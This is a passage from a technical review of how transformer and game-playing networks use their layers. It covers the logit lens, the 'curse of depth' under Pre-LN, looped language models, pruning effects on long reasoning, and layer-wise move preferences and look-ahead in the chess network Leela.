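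The third task was AIME24, 30 problems from a high-school maths competition. In the 14B base model, the cosine changed sign at layer 27 on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and at layer 30 on both GSM8K and AIME24. The change therefore came slightly later on maths, but no later on competition maths than on school maths. However, a model can solve a harder problem with a longer chain of easy steps, without using more depth per token.

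The measures give different estimates of how much depth goes unused. The cosine suggests that about a third of the layers only refine, while the logit lens suggests 5–20%. Neither directly measures whether one layer depends on another, and the logit lens readout can change late simply because the output head can't decode earlier layers. The skipping test, which Hu and colleagues repeated, provides better support. In both base and reasoning models, layers in the second half influenced later layers much less than layers in the first half did.

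### The curse of depth

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short argument for why late layers would change the stream so little. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent direction, the squared lengths add up, so after $L$ layers the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. One more vector of length 1 turns the stream by about 27 degrees after 4 layers, but by only 6 degrees after 100. To keep its influence, a late layer would have to add a vector about $\sqrt{L}$ times as long. Training could produce such layers, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, works against this.

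Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame Pre-LN for this problem. The derivative of a Pre-LN sublayer's output $y$ with respect to its input $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = I + \frac{\partial F(\mathrm{LN}(x))}{\partial x}$$

The normalisation divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the stream, so the second term shrinks as the stream grows. Once only the identity matrix $I$ is left, the sublayer passes any change in its input through unchanged and does little processing.

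How quickly later layers lose influence depends on how fast the variance of the residual stream grows. Sun and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but the bounds they prove allow anything from linear to exponential. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth. Sun and colleagues' formula, taken at face value, gives quadratic growth, because each layer multiplies the variance $\sigma^2$ by roughly $1 + 1/\sigma$, which adds about $\sigma$ to it. With linear or quadratic growth, late layers still lose influence, but more gradually than with exponential growth.

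The experiments support the link to normalisation. Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models, all of which use Pre-LN, and tested them on MMLU. For most layers beyond about the 18th, the removal made little difference. In BERT-Large, a Post-LN model, the late layers mattered most and the early ones least. BERT differs from the others in many ways, so the researchers also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation. They found the same contrast, which is good evidence that normalisation causes it in small models.

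Pre-LN can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen 3 32B has Pre-LN and still uses all its layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) also finds that Pre-LN models use their depth more if researchers add layers gradually during training.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$:

$$h' = h + S\big(\mathrm{LN}(h)/\sqrt{l}\big)$$

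This slows the growth of the stream. It gave a lower training loss than earlier normalisation methods in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, and the improvement carried over to fine-tuning.

It is less clear that LayerNorm Scaling makes the later layers do more. In the simple model with vectors of length 1, the hundredth update is about 10% as long as the stream. If the $l$-th update is instead $1/\sqrt{l}$ long, the hundredth is only about 4% as long, because the update shrinks more than the stream does. Any greater use of late layers would therefore have to come from how training adjusts the weights. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found no gain in the use of depth from LayerNorm Scaling on three measures, and the method seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers.

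The remedy also has limits in very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared methods at up to 512 layers. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, ordinary Pre-LN stopped improving after 256, and Post-LN training failed at 192 layers and above. Of the existing methods, only DeepNet, the source of the DeepNorm rule that Leela uses, kept improving at every depth tested.

### Using the same layers again

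If later layers only repeat a correction, a network should be able to use the same weights for all of them. Image classifiers can share weights between layers at a small cost in accuracy, and looped language models apply the idea to text. As *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes them, a prelude turns the input into vectors $\tilde{x}$, a core updates the hidden state repeatedly with the same weights, and a coda turns the last state into probabilities. Each loop computes

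$$h_{t+1} = R(h_t, \tilde{x})$$

Ouro and Huginn are two widely studied looped language models. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, explain how their designs differ. Ouro puts all its transformer layers in the core, the part that repeats. Models of Huginn's type also have separate layers before the core (the prelude) and after it (the coda). A model with two prelude layers, four core layers and two coda layers executes 20 layers when it loops four times. Such models can also stop looping early on easy tokens.

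Looping, or repeating the same layers, helps a model of a given size. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on the same data, one ordinary and one with four loops. The looped model scored higher on all 12 benchmarks, by 14 points on GSM8K and 10 on MATH. But it also did several times as much computation per token, so the result doesn't show that repeating layers is better than adding new ones.

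The gains stop early, usually near the number of loops used in training:

- *SanSi* (2026) reports that a model trained with four loops fell from 70.8% accuracy at loop 4 to 69.6% at loop 8. One trained with eight fell from 72.0% at loop 8 to 70.1% at loop 16.
- The model in *dLoop* (2026) generates text by diffusion, refining many tokens at once over several passes. After training with up to three extra loops, it did best with two, scoring 79.2% on GSM8K. With four or five, it stayed at about 78%.
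- In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), perplexity improved up to four loops and then levelled off. In a different set of runs, the best average over seven tasks came at 12 loops, but only with extra techniques, because simply looping the unmodified layers soon became unstable.

The choice of layers to loop also matters. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) held training compute fixed and got the best results from looping a few early-middle layers. Looping more of the network could do worse than not looping at all. This suggests that one repeated operation can replace part of a network more easily than all of it.

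Comparisons between looped and ordinary networks can also mislead when every network's stack runs the same number of times, because this takes some networks further past their trained depth than others. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) compares three ways to apply 24 layers: six layers four times, twelve layers twice, or 24 layers once. With 32 runs of each stack, the networks scored 0.907, 0.838 and 0.490 on one task, but 32 runs are 8 times the trained depth for the first network and 32 times for the last. When all three ran at 8 times their trained depth, they scored 0.907, 0.918 and 0.828 on the same task, and the differences were no longer statistically detectable. Looping may keep an advantage on other tasks.

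### What cutting the loops short measures

A common way to show that a model uses its depth is to stop it early and plot how much worse it performs. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) argues that this method mixes several effects. Stopping early removes computation, but it also gives the output head a kind of vector it never received in training.

They tested this on Sona, their own 543-million-parameter model for maths. After 16 ordinary layers, Sona runs one block four times and then a second block, with its own weights, four times. Because each block reuses its weights, the researchers could keep the number of applications at eight while changing what was applied. The loss is in nats, the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms:

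| What runs after the ordinary layers | Loss |
|---|---|
| First block once | 2.64 |
| First block eight times, repeating iteration 1 | 1.96 |
| First block eight times, using iterations 1 to 4 and repeating the last | 2.00 |
| Both blocks four times each, as in training | 1.22 |

Stopping after one application raises the loss by 1.43 nats. Repeating the first iteration closes 48% of this gap, and adding the second block closes another 55%. Using four distinct iterations instead of one contributes −3%, making the result very slightly worse. This last contribution was also close to zero in two other versions of Sona.

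Dau and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the apparent benefit of depth isn't due to depth. But their results can be read as more favourable to the idea that refinement can be one repeated operation. The distinct iterations of a block share all its weights and seem to differ only in a learned code for the iteration number, so their near-zero share shows that this code is of little use. Running the same block eight times instead of once still lowers the loss by 0.68 nats, though some of that drop may come only from bringing the vectors closer to a form that suits the output head. The largest improvement, however, requires a second block with different weights.

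To estimate how much of the gap came from the output head, the researchers divided all logits by one constant, chosen separately for each depth to minimise the loss. This removed 26% of the gap, though that share overlaps with the others. They then trained Sona for 1,000 more steps with a random number of applications each time. The share due to miscalibration fell from 30% to 5%, while the same amount of extra training at fixed depth left it at 27%. The whole gap also shrank from 1.40 to 0.12 nats, so Sona did almost as well after one application as after eight, although its loss at full depth was slightly higher than before.

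Sona is small and undertrained, and its accuracy on maths benchmarks is in single digits. Huginn is much larger, and its developers varied the number of loops throughout training, so it is better evidence of what looping can do. Its loss fell by about 1.8 nats as the number of loops increased, with no sign of the calibration problem. Nearly all the gain came in the first 16 loops, even though training used 32 on average.

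Huginn also converges on an answer. Its updates shrink from 92% of the state's length to about 2%, and a small disturbance fades by about 11% per loop. In Sona and two ordinary transformers, disturbances grew instead. Huginn is thus the only model Dau and colleagues tested that behaves like a method that repeats one step until it converges. They could not determine why, since random depth alone didn't produce this behaviour in Sona.

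### Small corrections and long reasoning

A model may depend heavily on its late layers even if they make only small corrections. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used three pruning methods to remove layers from two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. Qwen3-8B got worse only gradually on MMLU, where an answer is a single letter. But on AIME24, where a solution can run to thousands of tokens, its accuracy was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

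Wang and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tokens the models could use for thinking, from 512 to 8,192. Accuracy normally rises with this limit. After losing two or three layers, Qwen3-8B hardly benefited from more thinking, and removing just one layer did serious damage to s1.1-7B. The paper's introduction says that Qwen3-8B collapses on AIME24 after losing one layer, but the detailed results show that it keeps most of the benefit of longer thinking. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so small differences there mean little, but the larger drops are hard to dismiss.

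Even rare errors could have this effect over a long output. Suppose that removing a layer raises the rate of serious errors from 1 in 100,000 tokens to 1 in 5,000. Nobody would notice the change in a one-letter answer, but over 8,000 tokens the chance of avoiding any such error would fall from 92% to 20%. Models can sometimes catch their own mistakes, but pruning may damage that ability too. By an automated count, s1.1-7B checked its work and backtracked less often after pruning.

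In many of the failures, the model got stuck in a loop, repeating the same phrase. With one of the pruning methods, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that looped rose from 10% to 40% when one layer was removed and to 100% when two were. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions removed nearly all the verbatim repetition, but accuracy stayed well below the original model's. Retraining on far more data might still restore it.

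Pruning could also harm the model by miscalibrating its output, as stopping early did in Sona. Dau and colleagues found this effect in an ordinary Qwen model with layers removed. If that were the main problem, sampling at a different temperature, which rescales the logits in the same way, should have helped. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 3, but none restored the pruned models' performance. The models did best between 0.7 and 1, close to the original setting of 1.

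When Wang and colleagues removed the layers of s1.1-7B one at a time, almost every removal reduced its accuracy on long problems. Each late layer may slightly improve the choice of every token, and the model then builds on the chosen tokens in its next pass. This explanation is more likely than that the late layers compose. The model descends from Qwen 2.5 7B, and when Hu and colleagues skipped layers in a reasoning model from the same family, the late ones still had little influence on one another.

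## How a chess network's move preferences change with depth

Leela's last three layers account for 60% of the playing strength the network gains between input and output, and in most positions they also change its ranking of the moves. The late layers of a language model, by contrast, mostly make small corrections to its prediction.

### A tournament between layers

Sandmann and colleagues compared the layers by turning each one into a chess player. The player for layer 5 runs layers 0 to 5, decodes the result with the Post-LN logit lens and plays the move with the highest probability. There were 16 such players, including one that decodes the input before layer 0 and one that uses the full model. A separate Leela policy network anchored the rating scale. Every pair played 400 games from 200 standard openings, taking each side once per opening. A game ended as soon as the evaluation from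 Stockfish, another chess engine, put one side ahead by the equivalent of 13 pawns.

| Layer | Elo | Layer | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 7 | 1028 |
| 0 | 609 | 8 | 1030 |
| 1 | 655 | 9 | 1055 |
| 2 | 730 | 10 | 1082 |
| 3 | 832 | 11 | 1117 |
| 4 | 908 | 12 | 1356 |
| 5 | 993 | 13 | 1670 |
| 6 | 997 | 14 (full model) | 2268 |

The rating rises at every layer. However, the margin of error is about 10 points in the middle of the network, so layers 5 and 6 are effectively tied, as are layers 7 and 8.

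Sandmann and colleagues describe three phases: quick early progress, a long middle stretch with little change, and a steep climb at the end. The Elo rating rises by an average of 107 points per layer up to layer 5, 21 per layer from there to layer 11, and 384 per layer over the last three layers. By the usual Elo formula, layer 11 should score about 67% against layer 5, while the full model should score about 97% against layer 13, the layer just before its last.

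Ratings can make the end of the network look more important than it is, because a single bad move can lose a game. Suppose one layer blunders on 5% of its moves and a later one on 1%. Over 40 moves, the first has a 13% chance of avoiding any blunder and the second a 67% chance. A fairly small improvement in move choice can therefore produce a large gain in rating.

Puzzles are less exposed to this problem because each requires only a few correct moves. On a set of 10,000 puzzles, accuracy rose with depth at every level of difficulty. The early and middle layers could solve many easy puzzles but few hard ones, and the late layers brought the largest gains, particularly on hard puzzles. These gains were up to 24.8 times those of the middle layers, though a ratio this high also reflects how little the middle layers added. In an earlier version of the study, Sandmann and colleagues counted how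 many puzzles each layer was the first to solve, and the counts were highest for the first and last layers.

The lens shows only what the policy head can decode, so the middle layers could still be computing features that the late layers then turn into move preferences. Sandmann and colleagues note that the climb begins at about the depth of L12H12, an attention head that carries information about future moves to the squares of the current move.

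### How well the phases hold up

The tournament always used each layer's top choice. In a second one, the players instead picked moves at random, with the probabilities that their policies gave. Sandmann and colleagues also put all 16 players on Lichess, where they played bullet, blitz and rapid games (from fastest to slowest). Splitting the ratings at layers 5 and 11 gives these gains:

| | Input to layer 5 | Layer 5 to layer 11 | Layer 11 to full model |
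|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, top choice | 642 | 124 | 1,151 |
| Tournament, random choice | 764 | 66 | 491 |
| Lichess bullet | 254 | 88 | 1,147 |
| Lichess blitz | 270 | 131 | 1,153 |
| Lichess rapid | 379 | 201 | 1,165 |

The steep late gain is well supported, since it is almost the same in all three kinds of Lichess game as in the main tournament. It is smaller when the players choose their moves at random, probably because even the full model then occasionally plays a bad move.

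The boundary between the early and middle phases is less certain. The early gain is much smaller on Lichess, and in rapid games it is less than twice the gain in the middle phase. Some ratings also fall from one layer to the next. The blitz rating, for example, drops from 952 at layer 9 to 860 at layer 10.

The Lichess ratings, however, are less reliable than the tournament ones. Each has a margin of error of 45 points. Lichess allows these bots to play only other bots, few of which are weak, so the early-layer bots played the same opponents repeatedly. Many games were also repetitive, because the bots always played their top-ranked move after the first five moves.

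Another difference is that Stockfish didn't end one-sided games on Lichess, so a weak player that got far ahead still had to give checkmate and may often have failed. The player that decodes the input drew 24% of its games on Lichess, compared with 4% in the main tournament. This may partly explain why the early layers are closer together on Lichess.

### One puzzle, layer by layer

The ratings rise more smoothly than move preferences change in a single position. In the Lichess puzzle 62FeU, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 with check. White's h-pawn takes the knight, which opens the h-file, and Black's rook then delivers mate from h6.

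In chess notation, N stands for a knight, R for a rook and Q for a queen, while x marks a capture and + a check. The table shows each layer's top choice and the probability of the winning move, Ng3+:

| Layer | Top choice | Its probability | Probability of Ng3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Qf2 | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | Qxe5 | 23.4% | 0.1% |
| 4 | Qxb2 | 27.6% | 0.4% |
| 5 | Rxe5 | 24.5% | 15.2% |
| 6 | Ng3+ | 26.7% | 26.7% |
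| 9 | Qg1+ | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| 11 | Ng3+ | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| 12 | Rh6 | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| 13 | Ng3+ | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 14 (full model) | Ng3+ | 87.6% | 87.6% |

Layers 0 to 5 rank a capture first. Ng3+ ranks first from layer 6 to layer 8, but at layers 9 and 10 it falls well behind Qg1+, a check that loses the queen. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to favor queen checks in general, which is often right but fails here.

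Ng3+ leads again at layer 11 but falls behind Rh6 at layer 12. Rh6 is the last move of the winning line, so the top move at layer 12 is part of that line but comes one turn too early. Ng3+ regains the lead at layer 13, and the last layer raises its probability from 49% to 88%.

In other puzzles, the probabilities change very differently. In puzzle 9JvtA, the winning knight check has a probability below 3% from layer 3 to layer 12, then rises to 24% at layer 13 and 65% in the full model. A queen capture leads from layer 4 to layer 13. In puzzle 70v1B, the right capture already has 51% at layer 0 and 81% at layer 2, although a pawn capture briefly overtakes it at layer 3. Sandmann and colleagues chose these puzzles as examples, so the puzzles don't show how common each pattern is.

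### Reordering without growing confidence

Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's policy with the final one in 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Kendall's tau between the two policies' move rankings is negative in the early layers and stays low until about layer 12, where it rises sharply. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between the two distributions. Its median stays high until the last few layers, but in a small share of positions the policy is close to the final one from early on.

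Captures may be part of the reason tau starts out negative, because many of them lose material when the opponent recaptures. In 62FeU, the captures that lead at layers 0 to 5 all end up with less than 0.4%.

Tau gives so much weight to bad moves that its low values look more dramatic than they are. In 62FeU, the full model gives 34 of the 38 legal moves between 0.20% and 0.39% each, so their order hardly matters. Sandmann and colleagues tried to remove such moves by keeping only those that reach the top five at some layer, and the result was nearly the same. But in 62FeU this filter would still keep 20 moves, and in 120 of their 190 pairs the full model gives both moves less than 0.4%. The problem may be smaller in ordinary positions, where several moves are often good.

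The probability of the move that the full model ends up choosing is a better guide, because it ignores how the other moves are ranked. Its median is near zero in the first layers, rises roughly linearly, then rises faster at the end. The middle layers therefore bring the model somewhat closer to its final choice, even though they add little to the rating. At every layer, the final choice already has a probability of 60–80% in some positions.

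These measures show that the policy changes, but they can't tell a change of preference from a change of confidence. For that, Sandmann and colleagues also measured entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability more widely:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose the network settled on a ranking early and later layers only made it more confident. In the simplest case, they would multiply all the logits $z_i$ by a growing factor $\beta$:

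$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}}, \qquad \frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

The order of the moves would never change, so tau would be 1 at every layer. Entropy would fall steadily, because the variance of the logits under the policy is positive unless the logits are all equal.

In Leela, median entropy changes only slightly across the layers, while the ranking of moves changes a lot. This suggests that the layers reorder the moves, because entropy doesn't depend on which move has which probability. A policy that gives three moves 60%, 30% and 10% has an entropy of 0.90 nats, whichever move comes first. In 62FeU, the top choice has a probability of about 50% at layers 9, 12 and 13, but it is a different move each time. The early layers concentrate probability about as much as the later ones, but often on the wrong move.

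The median entropy is steady across layers, but at any given layer some positions have very high entropy and others very low. The last layer of 62FeU also clearly increases confidence. Training pushes the full model towards confidence less than it would if the training target always favoured a single move.

The policy may be able to change so late because the last layer's feed-forward sublayer adds a much larger vector to the stream than those before it. DeepNorm multiplies the old stream by 2.34, so an output that is as long as the stream and at right angles to it turns the stream by only about 23 degrees. A perpendicular output five times as long as the stream turns it by 65 degrees. A very large last output can therefore replace much of what earlier layers added.

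Sandmann and colleagues compare this to the residual sharpening that Lad and colleagues proposed for the last layers of language models. But the size of the output doesn't show which moves it favours, and the steady entropy suggests that the output doesn't simply sharpen the policy.

### Concepts and tactics in other game networks

A network can represent something about a position long before that information affects the choice of move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to detect human chess concepts. They found many, and showed at which depths the network represents them and when they form during training. Sandmann and colleagues describe their results as complementary, because the lens tracks preferences between moves instead of concepts.

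Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, found an example of early tactical information in Go. Leela Zero is an open-source recreation of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Its largest network is a 40-block residual network that learned to predict the results of tree search, as Leela Chess Zero's did. The network keeps 256 values, called channels, at every point on the board. Using a technique similar to the logit lens, Du found that some channels keep an interpretable meaning from block to block.

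Du then studied ladders, in which one player chases a group of the other's stones across the board. The attacker threatens to capture the group with each move, and the defender has to keep extending it. If the chase reaches the edge, the defender loses the whole group. But a stone in the path can save the group, so judging a ladder may require information from the far side of the board.

A single channel was by far the most important for this judgement, and it appears very early. Leela Zero is convolutional, so information about a distant stone takes several layers to arrive, and the channel appears almost as soon as that allows. The network therefore recognises at least one long forced sequence early in the pass, but this doesn't show when it settles on a move.

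### A sharp rise in a network that imitates people

Maia-3 is a family of chess transformers that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves, with an accuracy of up to 57.1%. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, Litman applied the logit lens to the smallest version, which has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. The project is independent work by a newcomer, who corrects the first interpretation in later parts.

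Litman collected 500 positions in which a knight can attack the enemy king and queen at once, a tactic called a fork. In 92% of them, the logit for the forking move first passed a chosen threshold immediately after the attention sublayer of layer 5. Attention could plausibly produce such a rise, because a fork depends on pieces on several squares.

The network might simply choose its best move at that point, whatever the move is. Litman tested this by looking at the second-best move and by changing the positions so that the knight attacked only the king, only the queen or neither:

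| Move | Share that first pass the threshold at layer 5's attention |
|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | 92% |
| Attack on the king only | about 70% |
| Attack on the queen only | 32% |
| Attack on neither | 6% |
| Second-best move in the position | 18% |

The sharp rise is therefore specific to certain moves, and it mostly comes from the check. When Litman removed the queen, the knight check was the network's top choice in only 34% of positions, yet it still passed the threshold at the same sublayer about twice as often. Litman also tested whether a fork is worth more to the network than its two attacks taken separately:

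$$I = z_{\text{fork}} - z_{\text{king only}} - z_{\text{queen only}} + z_{\text{neither}}$$

The result was close to zero through most of the network, so the two attacks contributed almost independently. It rose to about 1.5 logits near the end, which could mean that the last layers give forks some extra value beyond that of the two separate attacks.

One attention head in layer 5 had most of the effect. Removing it lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, and the fork stopped being the top choice in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in that layer lowered the logit by at most 0.14.

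The head isn't a general fork detector, although these results seemed to suggest it was. All the positions involved knight moves. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, Litman repeated the test on 250 positions where a pawn forks the king and queen, and removing the head changed the logit by only 0.10.

Litman now describes it as a head that evaluates knight moves. It supports those that create real threats and suppresses those that don't. It most strongly suppresses bad moves that attack nothing, whose logits rise by 0.78 when Litman removes the head, compared with 0.27 for bad moves that attack something.

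Part of this pattern may come from how Litman sorted the moves. A "good" move was the network's own top choice, and a "bad" move was one it ranked low. The head helps determine those rankings, so moves it supports are more likely to count as good, and moves it suppresses are more likely to count as bad. Ratings from a separate engine would give a cleaner test. The comparison between knight forks and pawn forks doesn't have this problem, so the evidence that the head mainly affects knight moves is stronger.

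The experiments cover only one small network at high skill settings, but they show that a single sublayer can abruptly change the logits of one kind of move. Leela's ratings combine all kinds of moves, so the long plateau in its middle layers could hide sharp changes in particular tactics.

Late reordering may also be less common in other chess networks. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) reports that the early layers of a chess-playing language model already identify moves that the final layer ranks highly. In Leela, the final choice typically has almost no probability that early. The two networks differ in design and training, so the game alone can't explain why Leela changes its preferences so late.

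## Planning ahead inside game-playing networks

The logit lens shows how Leela ranks moves at each layer, but not how the layers compute that ranking. A knight sacrifice could rise to the top of the ranking because the network represents the mate that follows, or because similar sacrifices usually won in its training games. The policy could look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to look for representations of the later moves in the winning line and test whether they affect the choice of the first move.

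### What would count as looking ahead

Look-ahead means representing future moves and using them to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues distinguish it from search, which also compares several lines of play. A network could look ahead without searching, for example by following one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, falling back on a safe-looking move without working out where it leads.

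In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning for programs that have no explicit model of their game. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. A program must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions.

The rival explanation is that the network has learned a pattern, which can be quite sophisticated. In the puzzle where White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it and a rook gives mate on h4, a network could find the sacrifice without working through the moves. It could learn that this knight move is often right when the black king is on h8, White covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn exceptions, such as positions where a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the check.

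| | What the network does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned pattern | Links a familiar arrangement of pieces to a good move | Success on familiar arrangements, failure on new combinations of them |
| Look-ahead | Uses a later move to choose the current one | A later move that researchers can decode, and a change in the current choice when they interfere with it |
| Search | Compares where several lines lead | Several lines represented at once, and a choice that depends on how they compare |
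| Planning | Forms, evaluates and follows a sequence of actions | A plan that improves when it is bad, and behaviour that follows the plan when researchers alter it |

Look-ahead is hard to distinguish from an elaborate stored pattern. Both require information about whether the rook can reach h4, so both would fail if researchers removed that information. They differ most clearly in how widely they apply. A stored pattern works in positions like those in the training games, while a general look-ahead procedure should also work in combinations that were absent from training.

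### Choosing the puzzles and altering the boards

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose winning lines last at least three moves, counting each player's turn separately. To remove those that simple rules of thumb could solve, they used Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
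- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line had one obvious continuation.

About 22,500 puzzles were left, or 2.5%. In 83% of them, compared with 47% in the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it.

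The researchers chose these thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the results. But they decided to filter with a weaker network only after experiments on ordinary tactical puzzles had given noisy results and often small effects. Jenner also says the mechanisms they found seem much less common in random positions. The findings come from positions where look-ahead should help most, so they can't show how much look-ahead contributes to Leela's play in general.

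Activation patching also requires a second board for each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but lowered Little Demon 2's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. They also discarded changes that clearly improved the player's position, because these often made a different move very strong. From the rest, they picked the one that changed Little Demon 2's policy least.

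On the resulting corrupted board, the winning move no longer works, for a reason that the weak network, Little Demon 2, mostly fails to detect. Putting an enemy pawn where it attacks the knight's destination would also spoil the sacrifice, but it would probably change Little Demon 2's output. Patching with such obvious changes would have found the parts of Leela that handle simple threats.

### The square of a move not yet played

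The first experiment tested which squares hold information that Leela needs. The researchers replaced one square's vector at one layer with its vector from the corrupted board and recorded how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the corrupted square and the square where the first move lands. This averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The comparison favours the other squares, because only the most important of about 61 is counted in each puzzle.

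The squares of the opponent's reply did not stand out in the same way, even in puzzles where the reply lands on a square of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation. They also suggest that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the player's first move look worse.

This experiment shows that Leela relies on information at h4 before any piece has moved there, but it doesn't show that this information represents the rook's move. A stored pattern could also mark h4 as a free square that a rook can reach.

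### One attention weight

The researchers next patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn to find out how information on the third move's square reaches the first move. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the example, this weight controls how much information from h4 the head adds to the vector at g6. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time" because it goes from a later move to an earlier one.

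They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once did much less damage, so zeroing alone doesn't explain the drop.

The result depends on the kind of puzzle. When the opponent's reply doesn't land on the square of the first move, zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more harm than zeroing the single weight. L12H12 therefore seems to specialise in sacrifices that the opponent accepts, which the filters made unusually common among the puzzles.

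Other heads appear to help compute the consequences of a future move. By inspecting attention patterns, the researchers found 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what the rook would attack from there.

To test this, the researchers took puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move. In the heads that match the piece making that move, they blocked all attention from its landing square except the link to its starting square. Leela could still represent the move, but could not use these heads to represent its effects. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

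This is harder to explain as a pattern tied to one arrangement of pieces, because the same heads handle moves by that type of piece all over the board. They probably also do simpler work, such as detecting which pieces already attack which squares. If so, Leela's look-ahead reuses general knowledge of how pieces move.

### Decoding the third move

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained probes to predict the third move. They copied the form of an attention score, which multiplies a vector computed from one square by a vector computed from another. Given the first move's landing square $t_1$, the probe gives each square $y$ a probability of being the third move's landing square $t_3$:

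$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big((U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1})\big)$$

Here $h_y$ is the vector at square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that reduce 768 numbers to 32. (The original formula adds a constant, which softmax cancels.) A second probe of the same form finds the piece's starting square.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy in predicting the landing square mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%, so the probes' own computation could not account for most of the 92%.

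A random network is a fairly easy baseline because it contains no chess knowledge. A probe on Little Demon 2 would be a stricter baseline, since that network represents chess positions but misses these tactics. The 92% also applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line. Without such a line, there would be no single third move to predict.

Together, the three experiments are good evidence of look-ahead in the selected puzzles, but they don't show how Leela finds the third move.

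### From the middle layers to the policy

In the early layers, patching has its largest effect at the square that differs between the two boards. The landing square of the third move becomes important in the middle layers, especially around layers 10 and 11. After layer 12, patching has its largest effect at the landing square of the first move. L12H12 contributes to this last shift.

The shift occurs as Leela's playing strength begins to climb steeply. In puzzle 62FeU, the lens also ranked the mating rook move first at layer 12. One might expect this if the network represented the future move strongly enough for the policy head to score it as a current one, though a single puzzle is weak evidence.

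The attention head L12H12 can't account for most of the improvement in Leela's ratings. Its most important weight has an effect above 1.5 in only just over a tenth of the puzzles, which the researchers selected because they require look-ahead, whereas the ratings come from whole games. Other heads in the last layers must contribute, and some of the improvement may be unrelated to future moves.

### Longer lines

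In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Cruz used the same fine-tuned network and 2,200 additional puzzles whose lines last exactly seven moves.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. Each new square gets the next number, so the example with the knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle: the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. A 123 puzzle uses three different squares. These patterns turned out to matter a great deal. For the fifth move, the effect of patching its landing square depended on how the last three moves were related:

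| Last three moves | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player captures the piece that just moved | 11233 | Weak |

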